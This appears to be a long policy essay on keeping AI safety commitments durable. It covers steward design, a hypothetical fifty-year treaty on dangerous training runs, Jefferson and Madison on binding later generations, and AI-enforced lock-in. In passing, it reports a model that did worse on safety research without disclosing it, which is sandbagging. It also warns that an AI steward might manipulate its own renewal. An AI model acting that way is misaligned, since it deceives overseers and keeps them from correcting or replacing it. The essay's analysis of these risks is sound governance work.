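Small first penalties suit only some breaches of AI safety commitments. Ostrom observed that the first fine was often too low to deter anyone, but offenders learned from it that others had noticed, and everyone else was reassured that they were not alone in obeying. That approach is sensible for a late safety report but would be reckless for an unapproved training run, where a single breach might do permanent damage.

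### A checkable duty and a separate income

When a duty is narrow, people can tell when it was broken and who broke it. The managers of Franklin's trust had to pay named recipients in a stated year, and a legislature twice failed to redirect the money. Nuclear inspectors know how many kilograms of material it takes to make a bomb. OpenAI's pledge of computing power specified a percentage but had no agreed way of measuring it, so the company could easily provide less than it promised.

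Precise commitments can also fail. Franklin's instructions for lending to young craftsmen were as exact as his release date, but they were obsolete within fifty years. Anthropic's promise to pause was much more specific than Google's principles, but the company still dropped it. A commitment should specify exactly what result it requires and leave the method open, and someone other than its maker must be able to act if that result does not occur.

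A steward with its own income can survive a dispute. When the US government froze Harvard's grants, the university could afford to sue. The Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors but could not defend itself once the Oxford faculty that housed it stopped it from raising money. A large fortune can also tempt others to seize it, as happened to the German abbeys in 1803. Even separate funding did not protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when its own director declined to request any.

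A steward should hold no shares in AI companies, and it should be unable to sell its veto if it runs short of money. Many of the resource systems in Ingram and Hong lasted even though their users had no right to sell their shares.

### Who appoints and who may change the rule

Staggered terms slow capture. President Erdoğan could replace Turkey's central bank governor overnight, while an American president who waits for ordinary vacancies needs years to fill most of the Fed's board. Dividing appointments among several parties also helps. Germany's two-thirds rule stops any one party from choosing the constitutional judges. At the Engelberg monastery, outside powers had manipulated the elections of most of the abbots who performed poorly.

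Staggered terms work only if the appointing party cannot also change the number of seats or dismiss the people in them. In Hungary, Fidesz did not wait for vacancies on the constitutional court, because it could add seats. Letting members choose their own successors avoids that danger but leads to slow drift, as it did at Oxford, where each generation of teachers hired the next.

The rule for changing a commitment should be hard to satisfy but not impossible. Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer, while Google's principles, which management could rewrite alone, lasted less than seven years. If the rule is too hard to satisfy, a policy that serves some interest group can stay in place after the balance of power has shifted, until the tension ends in a crisis, as Saint-Paul (2022) describes in *Book Review*. Alan Wolfe's *The Eternal Power Elite* gives the example of *Roe v.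 Wade*, the 1973 ruling that made access to abortion a constitutional right in the United States. Its opponents resented both the ruling and the way it took the question away from voters, and this resentment helped them organise. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling after 49 years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample, since its members have never amended it in more than fifty years. Instead, they have adapted it through review conferences every five years and side agreements such as the Additional Protocol. This suggests a treaty can last with a fixed text if its members have another way to update the details.

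Scheduled review can keep a commitment alive, as long as the commitment continues if nobody acts to renew it. Visitors inspect Benedictine abbeys every few years without asking whether the order should exist. New START and the First Bank of the United States had end dates, and both lapsed. Even without an end date, every review is an opportunity to weaken the rule. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in 2024 and again in 2026, and both times loosened the promise to pause.

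### Enforcers, supporters and power

Outside enforcers with the right to sue kept Franklin's trust on course, forced Germany to plan its emissions cuts beyond 2030 and have so far kept Lisa Cook in office. But enforcers may have their own aims. Pennsylvania's attorney general used his right to sue to stop the Hershey trust from doing what its trustees thought their duty required. Giving several kinds of people the right to sue makes it more likely that at least one of them will act, but it also brings more bad lawsuits.

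Some commitments have lasted without any enforcer. Wolfe points out that no American president served a third term for more than 140 years after George Washington left office, although no law stopped them from seeking one. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and because the limit was only a custom, nobody could challenge him in court.

People who would lose if a rule were repealed may protect it better than courts or custom do. In Paul DiMaggio's interview *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr distinguishes between entrenching a policy deliberately, such as by writing it into a constitution, and entrenching it through its effects. Many programmes of the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression, soon disappeared, but Social Security pensions survived because they gave millions of people a reason to keep them. Levinson and Sachs (2015) draw a similar distinction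 between formal and functional entrenchment.

An AI rule could win supporters in the same way, by paying every citizen a dividend. If the money came from licence fees, citizens would want more licences. It would be safer to fund the dividend from a general tax on computing and stop it if the government repealed the rule, although voters would still have some reason to want the AI industry to grow. Strong supporters can also work against a steward, as the people of Hershey did when they defended their jobs at the expense of the school.

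Starr warns that any of these protections may look entrenched only because no determined opponent has yet tried to undo it. The 1935 decision protecting American regulators from dismissal looked solid for decades until one ruling ended it.

Commitments also depended on how much power the steward had over the organization it was meant to restrain. The Novo Nordisk Foundation got the board it wanted within weeks because it held the votes and nobody could bypass it. OpenAI's directors had at least as much legal authority in 2023, but they depended on employees who could leave. A steward therefore needs control over something the developer cannot replace, such as chips or legal permission. Such control also gives others a reason to capture the steward, as happened with Turkey's central bank.

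### Several stewards

If every steward has weaknesses, it seems natural to use more than one. Suppose each of three stewards has a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, and they fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 94%.

Shared dangers lower that figure, as they do for archives of nuclear records. Suppose a shock such as a war or a revolution ends all three bodies in 30% of possible futures. If each body's overall chance of surviving is still 60%, its chance in the other 70% of futures must be about 86%. At least one of the three then almost always survives when there is no shock, so the overall chance that at least one survives is about 70%.

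| | Independent failures | Shared shock in 30% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three survives | 94% | 70% |
| All three survive | 22% | 44% |

Adding more bodies to the first three would not raise the 70% unless at least one was beyond the reach of the shock, in another country and legal system, as the surviving Swiss abbeys were. A U.S. Supreme Court ruling can strip dozens of American agencies of protection at once, but it has no effect on a Danish foundation. Being in another country helps less against pressures that cross borders. If one country drops its limits to win an AI race, its rivals have a reason to do the same.

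A record survives if even one archive keeps a copy, but a ban on training runs holds only while every country a developer could move to enforces it. A Swiss regulator that enforces the ban for fifty years cannot stop a training run in Texas. If a developer can choose among three countries and their failures are independent, the chance that all three keep enforcing the ban is 22%. With six countries, it is under 5%. In the three-country case, the chance is higher if some of the failures come from a shared shock, because they are then more likely to happen together.

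Extra stewards can also do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of September 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. A new guard may be a thief, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of these three effects. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these risks are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

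For AI, whether several stewards are safer than one depends on what they hold. Three public archives of a company's promises are safer than one, but storing a dangerous model's weights in three places gives thieves more chances to steal them. Three inspectorates that receive the same report may each assume that another has read it closely, so they should have separate jobs or reach their findings separately.

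### A fifty-year rule on dangerous training

Suppose governments want a fifty-year rule that nobody may train an AI system above a stated danger level without approval from outside the developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with stricter limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would have no end date, but it would be reviewed every three years, and members could leave with twelve months' notice.

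The draft gives a great deal to two governments. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the director, set the budget and approve surprise inspections, all by consensus. Either country could therefore veto a surprise inspection of its own sites, although both would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence services. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) spreads the work over four institutions, including national regulators and an international agency. The cases above suggest dividing it further:

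| Job | Body | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the ban and its purpose | A treaty, repeated in each member's constitution or laws | Repeal needs two votes with an election between them |
| Setting the danger level | A technical board that governments and scientific academies appoint in turn | It can tighten the level at once, but needs members' consent to loosen it |
| Inspection | An international inspectorate | The inspected country has no veto, and inspectors may not join a developer for five years |
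| Enforcement | National regulators and courts | No answer means no approval, and rivals that obeyed may sue |
| Funding | Charitable trusts in two countries, fed by a levy on AI chips | Ten years of costs in reserve and no AI shares |
| Archives | Universities and abbeys on several continents | Fixed publication dates and no model weights |

It matters most that limits be easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. One government could therefore restore the earlier, dangerous limit by withholding its vote. It would be safer to let a stricter limit stand until a majority of members rejects it.

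A hostile government is the hardest threat to withstand. An American president who wanted a military system above the limit could not lift the ban by dismissing the regulators, and if federal prosecutors ignored a breach, states and rival developers could still sue. But the president could leave the treaty after a year's notice. The draft would require a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters, which the United States would be very unlikely to do. Other members could stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment, but the chips already in American data centres would run for years.

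The design would turn a quiet decision to leave into a public one that takes a year, which may change some presidents' minds. It cannot stop a determined great power from leaving. If the United States and China each had a 1% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both were still members after fifty years would be 37%.

A rich company would rather change the rule than break it. It could hire inspectors when their five years are up, fund research that supports its position and challenge every refusal in court. The ban stays in force during a lawsuit, so delay would hurt the company more than the regulator. The levy is harder to withhold than a donation. The technical board is the weak point, since few people will follow its work and one obscure vote could be worth billions. The board should have to publish its reasons before members vote on any looser limit.

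The company might also hide a large run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rule based on computing power includes an independent technical check on the amounts developers report. Inspectors would need chip registers and power records from other sources.

An outdated threshold could make the rule ineffective even if nobody opposed it. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as one estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. That is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring, and 16 Nvidia H100 chips could do the training in about a week.

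Regulators do not agree on which way a threshold should move. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects it to rise, so that the rules continue to affect only a few frontier developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) stresses that efficiency gains make any fixed figure outdated, which points to a lower one. Each direction suits a different purpose. A threshold meant to spare small companies should rise with the frontier, but one meant to prevent a fixed level of danger has to fall as models need less compute to reach that level. The treaty must state which purpose its threshold serves, or a company will argue for whichever purpose suits it.

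The unit used to measure a commitment may also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of computing spent on pre-training, the first and formerly dominant stage of training. That measure went wrong because later training and the computing used to run a model now matter more. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that training triggers every existing threshold regime and that none imposes duties on running a model. It lists ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of old models.

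The board could use computing power only as a warning and define the danger level by what a system can do. Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so the board would have to approve training in stages, with tests at each stage and the power to stop the run. It could also lower the amount of computing power that triggers the warning every year unless it found a reason not to.

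Even this works only while dangerous training needs equipment that inspectors can find. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This might keep the threshold useful for longer, but inspectors would then have to watch scientists as well as data centres, and a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than 32,000 chips.

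## Whether later generations should be bound, and whether AI could bind them

If governments agreed a fifty-year ban on dangerous training in 2026, it would still apply in 2076, when nobody under 68 would have been old enough to vote when it was agreed. By Thomas Jefferson's reasoning, those people would owe it no obedience. He made this argument in a letter from Paris in September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. The letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the premise that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy its income without using it up.

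To find out how long one generation's decisions could last, Jefferson imagined people who all come of age at 21 and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, but at 54 for only one, since any longer debt would fall on people who never agreed to it. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a table of 23,994 deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with that many births a year and the same death rates would always have 348,417 adults, and half of those alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years. In a population of constant size, that is also when people who came of age after a decision become the majority. (At today's death rates in rich countries, the same calculation gives a little over thirty years.)

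Jefferson concluded that a nation could not validly borrow for more than 19 years and that every law and constitution expires after the same time. He extended the argument to land given long ago to churches, hospitals and colleges, so he would have offered little protection to most of the older stewards in this history. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because representation is unequal and factions take over legislatures. He considered a law with an end date "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". His objection is stronger against entrenched rules, which are designed to be hard to repeal.

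Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the idea was a great one but would not work. A constitution with an end date would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might have no government if nobody renewed it in time. If ordinary laws expired, property would lose value as each deadline approached. On debts, Madison argued that the living also inherit what the dead built. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invader, benefit future generations as well as the living, and he thought the existing American debt might be mainly for the good of posterity. He asked only that the living not owe more than they had received.

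Madison also relied on tacit assent, meaning that people accept a law if they don't object to it. Without this, he argued, even majority rule would fail, because every newcomer would first have to agree to be outvoted. But silence is poor evidence of consent when objecting achieves nothing, as Jefferson argued about repeal. Madison's weighing of the burdens on later generations against the benefits to them is more useful for AI. A ban that spares later people a catastrophe resembles a debt taken on to repel an invader, but a ban on systems that would have been safe burdens them for no benefit.

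### Ulysses and his crew

The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses at the mast a standard image of self-restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Others used the image to defend constitutions, arguing that they let a nation protect itself in calm times against its own later weakness. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens who argue about rights disagree honestly throughout, rather than thinking clearly at first and giving in to temptation later. He argued that a majority that entrenches its opinion gives one side of a continuing argument a lasting advantage and takes the question away from people with an equal right to decide it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster also doubted the comparison, because constitution-makers often want to bind other people.

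A laboratory that expects to be tempted by a profitable model is in much the same position as Ulysses, but a government that wants to restrain voters in 2076 is not. Waldron's objection applies fully to that government, because informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The best answer to Waldron is that some rules leave successors with more choices. A rule requiring elections every four years stops a majority from cancelling one, but without it later majorities could not choose a government. The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits this way in 1988. A ban on irreversible AI risks has a similar justification, because a parliament in 2050 could lift a ban on training but could not recall published model weights or undo an extinction.

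The benefit of keeping a choice open depends on learning something in the meantime. Suppose a new kind of system would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a permanent loss of 500 if it is not, with a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Building it now is worth 40 on average. If waiting brings a loss of 20 but shows whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 70 on average. If nobody learns anything, waiting is worth only 20, and the 10% risk remains. A ban therefore needs safety research alongside it.

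Waiting also does irreversible harm. Some patients would die of diseases that a forbidden system might have helped to cure, and a government that monitors chips and researchers to enforce the ban may keep those powers afterwards. Nor does every safety commitment protect successors' choices. There were good reasons for Google's old pledge on weapons, but preserving those choices was not one of them, because a later government can scrap most weapons. The argument supports only a narrow ban on things nobody could undo, and only if later majorities can realistically lift it.

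### What an unelected steward may decide

In the meantime, someone whom voters did not choose will usually have to apply the ban. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, proposes three conditions for giving such people power that politicians cannot easily interfere with. The public must have broadly settled what it wants, politicians must be unable to keep the promise credibly themselves, and the job must not involve big choices about distribution or basic values. Expertise alone is not enough, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians, as Tucker points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*.

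An AI steward meets the second condition fairly well, at least where a government expects to be tempted. The first condition, consensus on the goal, is harder to meet. People disagree about how much growth or military strength to give up for a smaller chance of an AI catastrophe, even though nobody wants one. Tucker thinks environmental policy lacks the necessary consensus, and AI policy looks more like environmental policy than inflation policy. The legislature should therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and the steward should only apply that decision.

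On the third condition, a body that rations licences to train large models decides who gets rich. It would have much less say in that if it approved every applicant that meets the safety standard.

AI safety still has no goal that outsiders can easily monitor. Tucker faced a similar difficulty with financial stability, because nobody had proposed a monitorable objective for managing the credit cycle. He proposed that politicians decide how much stress the financial system must withstand while keeping its core services running. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to protect model weights against a stated class of attacker and to be able to shut down every copy of a model within an hour, and have inspectors test both in drills. Everyone could see a failure, though passing would not show that a catastrophe was unlikely.

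His other rules are more procedural. Members should have one vote each and publish the principles that guide their discretion. The law should specify in advance how elected politicians can extend the body's powers in an emergency. If a body has two missions, each needs its own committee, and most members of each committee should sit only on that one. The American testing centre has two conflicting missions, since it must also defend AI companies against foreign regulation.

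Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors cannot publish what they know about a bank and outsiders can judge their work only after it fails. AI inspectors with access to trade secrets would be in the same position unless the law set a date for publishing their reports.

### Offices for people not yet born

The legislature that Tucker relies on represents only people alive now. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 to try to correct this. Its head, Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill or regulation he thought might harm future people and attach his opinion to it, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). A paper from the World Future Council (2016) adds that the commission could initiate bills. According to NCSDs' *National Commission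 for Future Generations*, the Council also believes that the commission had an informal veto. Shoham could delay a bill, and possibly defeat it, by asking for time to prepare an opinion.

His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. Some members had complained about the cost and about interference in their work.

Wales created a weaker office that has lasted longer. A 2015 Act set seven well-being goals for public bodies and established a commissioner who advises them and reviews their conduct. In March 2026, the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, judged the Act radical but its results mixed (*Fit for the Future*, 2026). Few members of the public know about the Act, and some witnesses complained of its "lack of teeth". The committee found the commissioner's formal reviews effective but said they were hard to fund because an accounting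 rule prevented him from carrying over reserves. It wanted the next government to consider letting him bring legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint and fund him directly.

The commissioner's own figures are more encouraging. Future Generations Wales' *A year of impact powering change* reports that his office gave advice 492 times and that public bodies or ministers have taken up more than half the recommendations in his 2025 report. These figures show that the office is busy and that people listen to it, but they don't measure whether later generations will be better off.

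A more concrete test is a motorway decision that has been reopened after seven years. In 2019 Mark Drakeford, then first minister, cancelled a relief road for the M4 around Newport on cost and environmental grounds. The Act's supporters often count this as a success, though cost alone might have been enough to stop the road. In October 2026 the commissioner, Derek Walker, urged a new government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Later that day ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived*). The government has ruled out the old route, but Drakeford's party now backs an amended version of it (Black, 2026, *A U-turn too far*).

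Future Generations Wales announced that Walker has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, but he cannot impose one. The Israeli commission had some power over legislation and lasted five years, while the Welsh office mostly advises and has lasted about ten. Two cases prove little, but they fit the pattern that stewards with more power attract more opposition. Both offices also had to guess what future people would want.

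### Institutions that AI could run

Advanced AI might create the opposite problem, in which later people know exactly what their predecessors wanted and cannot escape it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this will become technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely this is.

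The institution would first have to preserve a detailed statement of its values. A written rule leaves gaps, as the councils that banned usury discovered. The institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed hard cases with the founders at length, or even a digital emulation of a human mind, and consult it about new cases. Digital copies avoid the errors that build up when each generation retells a message to the next. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, and the institution restores whichever version most copies share. The chance that most copies are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

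Next, the institution would have to act on those values faithfully. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and hand over to people with different views. AI staff would not need salaries or successors, but they would have to keep learning as the world changed, and this might alter their goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting the original version of the AI to judge important questions. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders, and disagreement between them would be a warning sign. Less experienced copies would supervise those that had learned more, and the institution would often reset its AI staff to a tested state.

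Finally, the institution must be able to withstand any disruption. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster, and the paper cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. To withstand human opponents, the institution would need uncontested military and economic dominance. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the authors expect the price to fall so far that an AI could watch every person on Earth for a small share of total economic output.

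The argument assumes that AGI exists, that developers can align it with a chosen goal, and, for the longest timescales, that one institution dominates the world. It presents preservation and protection from disruption as solid, but faithful action as less certain. It does not require a perfect solution to alignment, because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods and forbid rival systems. Still, present systems give some reason for doubt. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

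If the concepts behind a goal change their meaning, it may also be unclear which interpretation of the goal is faithful. One reply is that a very cautious institution could forbid its systems to think about troublesome arguments, or stop philosophical progress altogether. That would keep the values stable, but most founders would presumably refuse to do it if they understood what they would be giving up.

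Holden Karnofsky finds the general idea plausible but thinks competition might prevent it. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he notes that a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. Competition might end if one country gained a large lead in AI, or if the major powers divided up territory that was easy to defend. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a dominant power on Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that lock-in could last forever, but it doesn't address concerns about the next thousand years.

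The philosopher William MacAskill describes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) how a dominant power could have AGI enforce a constitution. Every military and police system would obey the constitution, and stored copies of the original AI would settle disputes about its meaning. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. Such a treaty could stop members from withdrawing on a year's notice, but it would do so even when they had good reasons to withdraw.

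MacAskill also warns that power could become permanent without anyone planning for it. Leaders who secure power for ten years could use that time to secure twenty more, and then forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of failure shrinks at each step. If each of seven such terms had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding, and so of holding power for 1,270 years, would be only 48%.

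An AI steward could be faithful without making its founders' opinions permanent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, including orders from officials, and other scholars have extended the idea to treaties. Legislators could still change their minds, because such an agent would obey the law as validly amended. It would protect a safety ban from an official who ignores the law, but not from a majority that repeals it. Finnveden and colleagues likewise suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes.

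### When a faithful steward has a bad instruction

Girard's trustees excluded black boys for more than a century because they followed the terms of his will. A more faithful steward makes any commitment last longer, whether it is good or bad. Suppose a commitment has a one in five chance of being mistaken, and that it does 3 units of harm a year if mistaken and 1 unit of good a year otherwise. At a hazard rate of 0.45% a year, it lasts 222 years on average, for an expected net benefit of about 44. A steward with a tenth of that hazard rate raises the expected net benefit to 444, but also raises the expected loss if the commitment is mistaken from about 670 to 6,700.

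Ideally, mistaken commitments would end sooner than sound ones. Suppose reviews raise the hazard rate to 5% for mistaken commitments and to 0.9% for sound ones. Sound commitments then last only half as long, but the expected total rises from 44 to 77, and the loss from a mistaken one falls to 60. But these sums give every year equal weight. If one year without a ban is enough for an irreversible disaster, ending a sound commitment does far more harm than they show.

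A sunset clause, under which a rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it, is the modern version of Jefferson's proposal. It makes legislators reconsider the rule, but it also means the rule can lapse through neglect or deadlock. In 1994 the U.S. Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. The risk of lapsing also grows with each renewal vote. A rule that comes up for renewal every five years faces nine votes before its fiftieth year, and if it has a 95% chance of passing each one, it has a 63% chance of passing them all.

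A renewal vote can instead keep a rule in force unless a majority decides to end it. The New York constitution asks voters every twenty years whether to call a convention to revise it. Voters refused by a large majority in 2017, and the constitution stayed in force without the gap in government that Madison feared. Such a vote gives people who never agreed to a rule a regular chance to reject it. It suits a ban on irreversible risks better than a sunset clause does, provided the question reaches voters automatically, since a legislature may prefer to avoid it.

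Limiting a steward's term changes who applies the rule without changing the rule itself. Human stewards retire or die, but an AI steward would not, so the law would have to set an end date. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. An AI steward's authority is a good candidate for this approach, because when its term ends, the decision returns to people, who can renew the authority if they are satisfied.

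The ban should therefore continue until voters lift it, while its AI steward's powers should expire after perhaps ten years unless voters renew them. The steward must not run the vote or be the main source of information about its own performance, because it could use either role to secure another term. Human inspectors would also need to stay able to do the steward's job, because voters cannot realistically dismiss a steward that nobody can replace.
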